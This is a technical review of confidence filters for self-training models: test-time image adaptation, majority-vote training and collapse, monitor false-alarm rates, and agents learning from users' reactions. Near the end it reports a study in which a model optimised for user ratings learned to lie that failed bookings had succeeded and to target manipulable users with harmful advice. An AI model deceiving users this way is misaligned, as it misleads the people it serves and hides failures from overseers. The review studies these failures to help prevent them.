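A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked for. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they gave at least 90% confidence. The three measures barely correlated (−0.07 to 0.25).

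**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer will be right. It needs access to those activations and a set of labelled answers to train on, but once trained it adds almost no computation. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after the question but before the answer. As few as 160 labelled trivia questions were enough for robust results, and the probes also worked on questions about cities and birth years. On grade-school maths they were close to guessing. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe trained on programming tasks reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 when using only the length of the prompt.

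A probe may partly be detecting how hard a question looks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that activations raised the AUROC by only about 0.05, to 0.73, over a baseline that included features of the question, and the gain could have been due to chance. If a filter's score mostly measures how hard a question is, the filter will drop hard topics, including the answers the model got right.

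A judge model reads the request and the finished answer and decides whether the answer is correct. It can also read the user's next message for signs of a mistake. Judging takes one more model run per answer. Gulati and Wunder had three open models judge their own solutions to maths problems and used the probability of a "yes" verdict as the score. They then trained a probe on the activations from the same judging run. When reviewers could check 5% of answers, the probe caught more errors than the verdict in all six tests, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. But every probe did worse when it was trained on one set of problems and tested on the other, under slightly different running conditions.

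Using another company's model as a judge catches fewer mistakes than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Sánchez tested models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after a more lenient regrading.

No single uncertainty signal works best in every case. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 methods in *The Origins of Stochasticity* and found that the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Two methods based on agreement among a model's answers did best overall. Wang and Zhang got their strongest results on open-ended questions by combining agreement with stated confidence. For a developer who trains on self-generated targets, the extra answers needed to measure agreement are probably worth generating, since a score that takes less compute but lets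 confident mistakes through defeats the purpose of the filter.

### Confident for the wrong reason

Work on image models shows how a filter based on entropy can fail, but it also provides evidence for using one. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted a model to noisy photographs and found that including more pictures for which the model's predictions had high entropy made the result worse. Their method, EATA, drops those pictures.

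Low entropy is an unreliable sign of accuracy when the data is biased. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) used Waterbirds, a benchmark in which most training pictures show water birds in front of water and land birds in front of land. In the group of test pictures where the model did worst, it was least accurate on the quarter with the lowest entropy. The model had learned to recognise the background, so it could confidently mistake a land bird in front of a lake for a water bird. Adapting with an entropy filter made the model less accurate on this group than not adapting.

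The proposed remedy, DeYO, scrambles each picture to destroy the shape of the bird and measures how far the probability of the predicted label falls. A small fall means the model wasn't relying on the bird. DeYO trains only on pictures with low entropy and a large fall, and on Waterbirds it did better than the unadapted model.

Fixed thresholds had already done poorly in 2023. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues) applied several filters to Tent, which trains a model to be more certain of its own predictions. A confidence threshold of 0.9 let through 99% of the correct predictions, but only 64% of the predictions that passed were correct. With EATA's entropy threshold, the share was slightly lower, at 60%.

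One filter replaces the fixed confidence threshold with a comparison between two models. It keeps a picture only if the adapted model is at least as confident in the original model's label as the original model was. Wrong labels tend to fail this test because updates from the many correctly labeled pictures lower the adapted model's confidence in them. Of the predictions that passed, 85.5% were correct, and the adapted model's accuracy rose to 83%, compared with 63% under the confidence threshold. The method requires keeping a frozen copy of the original model and running both models on every input.

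### Why a good threshold goes stale

Even a well-chosen threshold applies to only one version of a model, because every update changes the confidence scores. Some kinds of training raise the scores regardless of accuracy. Tent, for example, trains a model to minimise the entropy of its predictions. With two possible answers, moving from 70% to 90% confidence cuts the entropy from 0.61 to 0.33, whether or not the favoured answer is right. Tan and colleagues point out that this produces overconfidence even on pictures too damaged to identify.

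In the example of 1,000 episodes, suppose that a week of such training raises confidence above 80% for every episode in the 60–80% band, with no change in accuracy. A threshold of 75% now passes 920 episodes instead of 800, and the share of wrong targets rises from 5% to 8.3%. A developer who watches only coverage may mistake its increase for progress.

Dropping the 20% of episodes with the lowest confidence each day would prevent this kind of drift, but it can't help if confidence also gets worse at ranking right predictions above wrong ones. Lee and colleagues found that after Tent had adapted through 50 rounds of corrupted images, its confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.58. The change in confidence from the original model still had an AUROC of 0.89.

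Tan and colleagues changed the training objective to limit overconfidence. Their revised method, EATA-C, trains the full network and randomly reduced versions of it to agree in their predictions, which doesn't require any of them to become more certain. Where their predicted labels differ, the method lowers the model's confidence.

These results come from image classifiers that train on their own predictions. Scores might drift less in a chatbot that learns from corrections. But a language model's scores also change when a developer replaces it with a larger one. Ou and colleagues found that larger models gave lower uncertainty scores on every method they could compare, so a threshold set for the smaller model would let more episodes through. Gulati and Wunder advise checking a score again after any change to the model, the data or the way it runs. A system that updates every few hours would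 therefore need a recalibrated threshold after each round of learning.

### Flags and false alarms

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is right, while a monitor may be designed to detect something much rarer, such as an attempt to manipulate the model, so the error rate of its flags has to be calculated separately. When the target is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false flags than true ones.

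Suppose that 1% of episodes are bad and that a monitor flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 are bad and 9,900 are harmless, so the filter removes 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 harmless episodes. If the monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad ones, it flags 585 in total, and 85% of them are harmless. Catching all 100 would only lower that share to 83%. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9%.

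The same monitor would look far better if it were used to detect ordinary wrong answers, which make up 12% of the episodes in the earlier example. It would flag 1,080 wrong answers and 440 right ones, so 71% of its flags would be correct.

Dropping the flagged episodes still cuts the share of bad ones from 1% to about 0.1%, but it also discards 5% of the harmless ones. A service with 400 million requests a day, like Cursor's Tab, would lose nearly 20 million harmless episodes a day. It has enough data to spare them, provided that the false alarms aren't concentrated in one subject, such as medicine or computer security.

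Counting every flagged episode as a failure would be much worse, because the model would receive 495 undeserved penalties for every 90 deserved ones. Holding flagged episodes for review makes better use of the monitor. One in every six or seven of them is bad, compared with one in a hundred of all episodes, and reviewers can return the harmless ones to training.

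## Training on the model's own answers

A confidence filter is most useful when a model trains on its own answers. Researchers have used such filters for more than a decade in pseudo-labelling, where a model labels new data and then trains on those labels as if a person had supplied them.

FixMatch, which researchers at Google published in 2020, is a well-known version for images. It makes two copies of each unlabelled picture, one slightly altered and one heavily distorted, and the model labels the first. If the model gives its label a probability of at least 95%, FixMatch trains it to give the same label to the distorted copy. Otherwise FixMatch skips the picture but keeps it in the training set, so it may pass later once the model has improved.

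The main danger of pseudo-labelling is confirmation bias. Training on a wrong label that passes the threshold raises the model's confidence in that label, so the same mistake passes more easily next time. FixMatch limits this by training on some correctly labelled pictures at every step. A deployed model that adapts to its own inputs usually has no correctly labelled examples, unless the developer pays for true labels on part of the data.

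### Why test-time methods began to filter

The test-time method Tent needs no labels, because it lowers the entropy H of each prediction directly. Suppose there are two possible answers, the favoured one has probability p, and z = ln(p / (1 − p)) is its log-odds. The push that Tent gives to z is

−dH/dz = z × p(1 − p)

The push is positive whenever p is above 50%, so each training step makes the model more confident in the answer it already favours, whether or not that answer is right. The push is 0.10 at p = 60%, 0.22 at 80% and 0.05 at 99%. Training therefore reinforces a mistake held at 80% confidence more strongly than one held at 60%.

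With many classes, training on very uncertain predictions can still do harm, so EATA skips them. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* that an uncertain prediction gives an unreliable direction for the update.

EATA gives each picture the weight

w = exp(E₀ − E) if E < E₀, and 0 otherwise

where E is the entropy of the prediction and E₀ is the threshold. For 1,000 classes the usual threshold is 0.4 × ln 1,000, or about 2.76. A prediction with entropy 1 then gets a weight of 5.8, one with entropy 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with entropy 3 gets nothing. EATA therefore combines dropping with weighting.

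EATA also has two parts that don't depend on confidence. One skips pictures whose predictions resemble the running average of earlier ones, because learning from them would be redundant. The other penalises changes to weights that matter for the original task. The entropy threshold needs to be set carefully. Tan and colleagues found that EATA did best with a factor of 0.4 to 0.5 in the threshold, and that a much stricter threshold removed too many pictures.

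SAR, a later method by some of the same researchers, addresses a more extreme failure: on severely damaged pictures, Tent can make a model put every picture in the same class. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapt in the Wild* that the gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, grew sharply as this collapse began and then shrank almost to zero. Large gradients are hard to filter out directly because their normal size varies between models, so SAR filters pictures by entropy, which removes some of those with large gradients.

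Other pictures pass the filter because their entropy is low, but they still produce a large gradient. SAR tries to make them less harmful by looking for weights at which a small change to them barely affects the entropy. At each step it finds the small change to the weights that would raise the entropy most, and computes the update at those changed weights.

SAR also resets the model to its original weights if the average entropy falls below a very low limit, because a collapsed model assigns almost all probability to one answer.

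*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) compared Tent and SAR on the same models. On a stream of images that mixed 15 kinds of damage, one model scored 39.8% without adaptation, 33.1% with Tent and 53.7% with SAR. SAR's gain almost disappeared on medical images. Averaged over four datasets, it raised one model's score by 0.3 points and left another's unchanged. SAR also searches for stable weights, so these figures don't measure the effect of its entropy filter alone.

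### What happens over a long run

Most early tests were too short to show whether a filter prevents collapse or only delays it. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a test ten times as long as the usual one. Each run contains 7.5 million pictures, and the type of damage to the pictures changes gradually, for example from fog to rain. They counted a model as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same model without adaptation.

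The table gives average accuracy on the usual test and on the medium-difficulty version of the long test. ETA is EATA without the penalty for changing important weights.

| Method | Usual test | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Adjusting to each batch's average and spread, with no training | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent: no filter | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| ETA: filters | 43.8% | 1.1% |
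| EATA: filters and weight penalty | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb: ETA's filters and regular resets | 46.5% | 38.9% |

On the usual test, filtering raises accuracy by 28 points over Tent, although part of the gain comes from EATA's similarity filter. On the long test, a model using the same filters ends at about 1% accuracy, slightly worse than Tent.

RDumb keeps ETA's filters and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 pictures. The resets raise accuracy on the long test from 1.1% to 38.9%. The damage must therefore come from updates that pass the filter, and it must take time to build up. Resetting limits that time without any need to identify the bad updates. It also outperformed EATA's weight penalty. With a different image model, EATA scored 38.5% on the long test, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%.

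*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after each reset because the model loses its useful adjustments along with the harmful ones. The developer also has to choose the interval between resets. In *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-Timescale Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried four arbitrary reset times and found that none did better than never resetting.

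Their alternative watches how often the model changes its mind about a picture between one version and the next, weighted by its confidence. When this measure, L, starts to rise quickly, the method mixes the original weights back in:

new weights = λ × original weights + (1 − λ) × current weights, with λ = L / (L + lowest L so far)

If L has risen to three times its lowest value, λ is 0.75, so three quarters of each new weight comes from the original model. The method raised accuracy on the long test to 43.7%. It averaged 40.2% over all five tests, compared with 37.9% for RDumb.

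### How a small bias becomes a collapse

Nielen and colleagues trace collapse to a bias that exists before any adaptation. Before adaptation, their model labelled 25.5% of photographs with artificial fog as geysers, although only 0.2% were. After entropy minimisation, it labelled 99.3% as geysers. Fog presumably makes many scenes look like steam, and each update then made the model more confident in the label it was already overusing.

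The same thing happened with tissue samples from a hospital whose images differed from the training data. About half the samples contained tumours, but the model labelled only 15% as tumours before adaptation and none afterwards. At another hospital, the model started with a milder bias, labelling 37% as tumours, and adaptation raised the share to 48%, close to the true 50%. The method was the same in both cases, so whether it helped depended on the starting error.

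Nielen and colleagues correct the bias without dropping any pictures. They divide each picture's loss by the product of the number of classes and the share of predictions that went to that picture's predicted class. If a model labels 85% of pictures as normal and 15% as tumours, each "normal" prediction gets a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and each "tumour" prediction gets 1/(2 × 0.15) = 3.33. The two classes then have equal total weight.

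On the medical images, this correction raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points for one model and 2.6 for the other, and it eliminated the complete failures that occurred with Tent on some pairs of hospitals. An entropy filter can't detect this kind of bias because it evaluates each prediction separately, and the model may be highly confident in each wrong "normal". The correction depends on a good estimate of how often the model predicts each class, and it works less well when the true mix of classes is very uneven or keeps changing.

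### Learning from unsure pictures

Some pictures fit none of a model's classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a model trained on animals and vehicles. Making the model more certain of any answer would be wrong, so EATA's rule would ideally drop the picture. UniEnt instead trains the model to be less certain about it.

UniEnt uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare each picture with typical examples of the known classes. It lowers the entropy of predictions for familiar pictures and raises it for unfamiliar ones. In simplified form, it minimises

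ΣH(familiar) − α × ΣH(unfamiliar)

UniEnt leaves unfamiliar pictures out of training when α is zero, and trains the model to be unsure about them when α is positive. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced UniEnt and added it to several existing methods. The paper reports gains of more than 40 points in settings where the original method had nearly failed, but small losses in a few others.

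*Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) compared UniEnt with EATA on pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers. The two methods were almost equally accurate on the known classes, at about 84.5%, but UniEnt was better at telling known classes from unknown ones, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.82. On a harder set with 100 known classes, UniEnt was also more accurate, at 59% against 53%. EATA had therefore wasted useful information about the limits of what the model knew by dropping the pictures the model was unsure about.

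The method can fail badly if it sorts the pictures incorrectly. In one test, the frozen model misclassified more than half of the familiar pictures as unfamiliar, so UniEnt trained the adapting model to be less confident in answers it should have learned. Sorting by the adapting model's own entropy worked well for about 300 batches. After that, errors accumulated because training made the model even less certain about pictures it was wrongly uncertain about, a form of confirmation bias that reinforces mistaken uncertainty instead of mistaken answers.

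Their solution uses both the adapting model and a slower copy, whose weights are a running average of recent versions. If both models' predictions are uncertain, the method raises the entropy. It drops a picture only if the adapting model's prediction is uncertain and the slower copy's is not. In the test with house numbers, this brought accuracy to 87.5% and the AUROC to 0.98, with some help from a second technique that combines the predictions of three models.

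### Majority votes in language models

Language models can train on their own answers through a majority vote. The method suits questions with short final answers that a program can compare, such as maths problems. For each problem:

1. The model writes several solutions, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the target.
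4. Each solution that reaches this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other solution gets 0.
5. An update makes the rewarded solutions more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose five of eight solutions end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. Solutions with the most common answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 5/8 = 0.625. A common training method subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves 0.375 for each solution that ends in 12 and −0.625 for each of the others. If the right answer is 15, the update penalises the two correct solutions.

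He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive where this leads. Let p be the probability of the majority answer before an update. If the update went as far as its reward allowed, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. A smaller β permits larger changes.

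If β = 1 and a wrong majority answer starts with a probability of 0.60, the first update raises that probability to 0.6e / (0.6e + 0.4) = 0.80, the second to 0.92 and the third to 0.97. Each update multiplies the odds in favour of the majority answer by e (about 2.718), whether or not the answer is right.

Real training approaches the same result more slowly, because each update goes only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1. They call this sharpening. The relative probabilities of the solutions that reach the majority answer don't change, so training multiplies the probability of a lucky guess by the same factor as that of a sound argument.

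Sharpening can still improve a model. Suppose a model is given 100 problems. On 70 of them, the right answer has a probability of 60% and wins the vote. On the other 30, a wrong answer wins and the right one has a probability of 30%. If the model tries each problem once, it gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 right on average. After complete sharpening, it gets all of the first 70 right, which raises its score from 51% to 70%, but it no longer has any chance of solving the other 30.

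He and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a related reward that favours solutions to which the model assigns high probability. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

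### From early gains to collapse

In practice, accuracy eventually falls. If each problem were sharpened separately, it would level off instead, as it does at 70% in the example. In *M-GRPO*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Qwen3 model by majority vote on maths problems without their answers. Its accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 61.5% to 79.2%, then dropped to 47.5% by the end of training. Using more solutions per vote delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

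He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five kinds of self-generated reward. They varied the randomness of the solutions, the number of solutions per problem, the batch size and the penalty for changing the model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through 17,000 problems. The reward kept rising as accuracy fell, because the model's answers became more consistent with one another.

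The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution led to very short solutions, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting.

How long a model can train before collapsing depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy at the start. One Llama model failed within 40 steps, while a Qwen model that had already trained on worked solutions still gave most of its rewards to correct answers at the end of the run. Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

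One result counts against the claim that wrong targets are always harmful. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was clear but wrong. The model soon settled on wrong answers to these problems, yet its scores on two other maths tests improved. They suggest that such a small set changes the model only locally, while the general tendency to choose its most common answer carries over to problems where that answer is right. The harm from a wrong target therefore depends partly on how much other training goes with it. A deployed system handles far more than 128 problems, though it could restore its weights after each small set, much as RDumb does.

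Bai and colleagues prevented the fall in accuracy by adding a slowly changing copy of the model to the vote. The copy's weights are a running average of past versions, and it writes a fifth to a quarter of the solutions, so the target can't shift as quickly as the model. This kept accuracy at 79.7% to the end of training.

They also filtered solutions by confidence, but they removed the most confident ones, whereas the proposed safeguard would remove the least confident. If the middle half of the solutions to a problem have entropies between 0.4 and 0.8, the filter removes any solution with entropy below 0.4 − 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.1. This is meant to stop the model from settling on one approach too early. The filter made almost no difference on the main test, where accuracy with it was 79.75%, but it improved results on some other tests.

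### How collapse spreads between problems

A mathematical model published in October 2026 explains why more problems make collapse more likely. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers N problems that each have two possible answers, plus and minus. The log-odds of plus on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The first term, uᵢ, applies only to that problem. The second, v, affects all problems, like a preference for a certain number or format, and λ is its strength. Training changes v on every problem but changes each uᵢ only when its own problem comes up, so each uᵢ receives 1/N as much training as v.

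With three solutions per vote, the average update to a problem's log-odds is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of plus. F pushes each problem towards its current favourite, and the push is strongest when the favourite has a probability of about 79%. Suppose that half the problems lean towards plus and half towards minus, and that chance gives all of them a slight nudge towards plus. Below 79%, the nudge strengthens the push on the first half and weakens it on the second. The net effect is another nudge towards plus, and the shared preference grows. Above 79% the effect reverses, and the nudge dies away.

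To avoid collapse, the model must therefore become confident in its own answer to each problem before the shared preference takes over, and it gains that confidence more slowly when there are more problems. In one set of simulations, the model started with 62% confidence in its favourite answers, and the tipping point was about 536 problems. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%, but with more, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem and accuracy fell to 50%, while the reward rose to almost 1. Raising the starting confidence from 54% to 75% moved the tipping point from 189 problems to 8,740. Models that started above 79% never collapsed, even with ten times as much training.

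That last result is a good argument for a confidence filter, since dropping problems on which the model is undecided would remove the ones that amplify a shared error. Ding similarly suggests training first on problems where the model is already confident, but hasn't tested this. The filter would protect only against collapse. In the simulations, the model initially favoured a wrong answer on one problem in five, and a model that starts out confident keeps those errors.

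The protection was also weaker in a real network. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type behind most language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. In one version, nearly all the starting answers were outside the unstable range, so the theory predicted no collapse, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. A redesigned network with essentially no shared preference never collapsed.

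Ding also tried rewarding the network for balancing its answers between plus and minus. This stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often. A monitor that checks only for repeated answers would miss this failure. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so developers can't directly use the 79% boundary as a threshold.

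### The confident errors that remain

The image experiments test confidence filters directly, while the language-model experiments mostly show what such a filter would have to prevent. He and colleagues rewarded the model for giving its majority answer, even when the majority was weak. Requiring stronger agreement would probably remove many bad training targets, but it would still let through every problem on which the model makes the same mistake nearly every time.

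In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, 40 wrong targets pass the filter. Suppose the model gives one of them a probability of 90%. By the sharpening formula with β = 1, two full updates raise that probability to 96% and then 98.5%. The errors that pass the filter become harder to detect from the model's confidence, and the model produces the right answer less and less often.

A stricter threshold makes this kind of training safer but reduces how much the model gains from it. Keeping only the 500 episodes with at least 95% confidence cuts the number of wrong targets to 10. But the model already gives the other 490 answers almost every time, so training on them can raise the probability of each by at most five percentage points.

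A developer who has only the model's own answers should still filter them, train on small sets and return regularly to the original weights. None of these measures separates confident mistakes from confident correct answers. Doing so requires information from outside the model, such as a test result or a correction.

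## Training on users' reactions

A user's reaction comes from outside the model, so it can expose a mistake that the model makes with full confidence. But it only shows what the user thought of the result, and the user may be polite, mistaken or unable to check. A filter for this kind of training has to select reactions by how well they reflect what happened, which the model's confidence in its own answer doesn't measure.

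Users' reactions are worth the trouble of learning from, because they often contain information that a model can't supply itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested two models on 1,000 replies where the real user's next message pointed to a problem. Each model tried to improve every reply, with and without that message. The larger model fixed 89% of the problems with the message and 70% without it, while the smaller one fixed 53% and 26%. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because a judge model decided what counted as fixed, and its verdicts on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's.

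The same experiment gives a reason not to let a model decide which reactions are useful. In some cases, only the revision made with the user's message solved the problem. A judge model that compared the two revisions preferred the successful one in 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9% of the messages applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, one user may ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan, but another user asking for a pasta recipe may want meat.

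### A shopping agent that learns overnight

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small language models through weeks of learning from their own work. Most of the tests use a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone, in a simulated online shop called WebShop. Each day has five steps:

1. The agent works through 30 shopping requests. It searches, browses, and either buys something or runs out of steps.
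2. A simulated user reacts to each attempt.
3. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
4. Overnight, the system trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the new lessons and a selection of recent ones. The original weights stay fixed.
5. The next morning, the agent takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on, with a score from 0 to 100.

Kongsilp calls one run of this loop a life. The study covers 127 lives, some a year long. The first experiment varied only the judge, with five lives per judge, although one self-judging life crashed early.

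| Judge | What the judge uses | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | The type of reaction, read without error | 41.6 |
| The agent | Its record of the attempt | 27.0 |
| The agent, with feedback | Its record and the user's words | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

By day 7, the lives in which the agent judged itself without feedback averaged 55, close to the 62 of those judged by the true outcome, but every self-judged life then declined. Kongsilp ran five lives with the fourth judge for a year. Their average score reached 52 on about day 6, fell back to its initial 15 within another eight days, and was 5 at the end of the year. Slowing the training or freezing older adapters did not stop the decline. This pattern resembles the collapse of models that train on their own majority votes. Hearing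 the user's words did not prevent it as long as the agent itself interpreted them.

In WebShop, the agent learned little except to finish a purchase. Before training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of lessons based on the true outcome, it did so in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. Agents that collapsed bought something in only 4%. A skill this simple may be unusually easy to teach or destroy with a few lessons.

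### How polite users ruined three lives

Kongsilp next gave the judging to a separate model with frozen weights, trained to interpret reactions. This reader receives the user's request, next action and words, but nothing about the agent's work. It gives a score of 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for partly wrong, 0 for wrong, or no score if the reaction is unclear. The system then treats the attempt in one of four ways:

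- A score of 100 makes it a full lesson.
- A score of 80 makes it a lesson with half the weight.
- A low score makes the agent try again with a hint. If the user approves of the second attempt, that becomes the lesson.
- If there is no score, the system drops the episode.

The first version of the reader was tested with a user who reacted plainly to each outcome. Its lives averaged 39.7 on day 14, compared with 16.1 for agents that judged themselves with the user's words. With five lives each, the difference could be due to chance.

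The second version faced a more realistic user. When the agent bought nothing, this user gave up half the time, often politely. In one case, the user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 and, after the agent bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader scored this reaction 100 with 92% confidence, so the failed attempt became a training example.

Three of the five lives trained on one to three such attempts on the first night. By the next morning they scored between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14. Raising the reader's confidence threshold from 65% to 90% would still have let the loafers through. A larger reader might not solve the problem either, because the reader learned from labels by a 32-billion-parameter model that misread as approval about half of the polite complaints and sarcastic remarks it had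 written itself.

The first night is dangerous because there are so few lessons, from zero to six in the lives that used a reader. Across all three versions of the reader, seven of the 20 lives trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never received a lesson.

### Abstaining on unclear reactions

In the third version, the reader first judges whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and then gives a score. Sarcasm, hedging, silence, thanks for the effort and moving on without a word don't count as clear verdicts. This version uses the score only if the reader is at least 80% confident that the verdict is clear and at least 70% confident in the score.

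Kongsilp compared the two versions on 2,622 recorded reactions. The share of polite complaints and give-ups that the reader misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. But the share of plain acceptances it counted as a yes also fell, from 70% to 59%.

With this reader, four of the five lives were at 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 for lives judged by the true outcome. The fifth had fallen to 0 after training on a single give-up on the first night. The other four then fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, while the lives judged by the true outcome still averaged 62.

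Having too few lessons may have caused the fading, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether it did. The agents received about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when judged by the true outcome, and learned from only 10–13% of their own good attempts. Bad lessons don't explain the fading, since only 2–10% of the four lives' lessons were failures. The lives with the first reader had even fewer lessons, at most seven in two weeks, and most of these lives kept their gains. However, they ended on day 14, and the gains might have faded later. A life judged by the true outcome but limited to two lessons a day would show whether scarcity was the cause, and nobody has run one.

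Another possible cause is that the agent trained too often on the same few purchases. Each night's training includes the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so a lesson is reused for about two nights when there are 20 new lessons a day, but for more than 20 nights when there are two. If repetition is the cause, a developer who drops most episodes should also train less on the rest.

Across 97 two-week lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Part of this correlation is circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Comparing first nights gives better evidence, because all lives start at about the same level.

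Other limits are harder to get around. The models are tiny, and a larger one may be better at judging itself. All the users are simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shopping user. The instructions for labelling the third reader's training data include an example of a user giving up that is almost identical to the one about the loafers, so the reader's success with that kind of reaction isn't an independent test. Unlike the others, the judge based on the true outcome allowed no second attempts, which may account for part of its lead.

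### What the user cannot see

The shopping user always knew whether a purchase was right. Kongsilp removed that advantage by moving the third reader to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders under a written policy. The benchmark checks the final state of a database, but the customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation.

Only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and mistakenly called the result perfect when the agent hadn't completed the task. The reader correctly interpreted the customer's reaction as satisfaction and scored the conversation 100 with 99% confidence.

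A short formula gives the share of accepted lessons that are real successes. Suppose the agent completes a share s of its tasks, and users clearly approve of a share a of the completed tasks and a share b of the failed ones. Then

share of successes among accepted lessons = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

If users can't tell success from failure, a equals b and the result is s. The filter then does no better than choosing episodes at random, however well it interprets the users' words.

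Before any training, customers on the retail tasks approved of 50% of the completed tasks and 6% of the failed ones. If an agent that completes 30% of its tasks learned only from the episodes customers approved of, 78% of those episodes would be successes. On the airline tasks, customers approved of 6% of the completed tasks and 30% of the failed ones, so only 8% of the episodes the same agent learned from would be successes. In some airline tasks the correct response is to refuse, so customers may have approved when agents broke the rules. These rates are based on only 34 approvals in 292 conversations.

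When a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on these reactions, its exam score fell from 23% to 4%, averaged over three lives of 30 days. When it was trained on the true outcome instead, its score fell to 13%. About three quarters of the lessons in those lives were airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. It improved on those tasks but got much worse at phone support, which it never practised. With three lives for each method, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was much wider on airline tasks alone, at 2% against 35%.

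Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and using other evidence elsewhere. Some of that evidence, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking, arrives late, which is a reason to hold an episode instead of deciding the same night whether to learn from it. A system can also learn from what users do instead of what they write, and some coding agents already learn this way.

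A stronger training method can turn this blind spot into an incentive to deceive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

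In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. Williams and colleagues used other models to remove problematic conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Such a filter doesn't remove the reward for misleading users, so the model can still earn it in ways the filter misses.

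### Using part of a reaction

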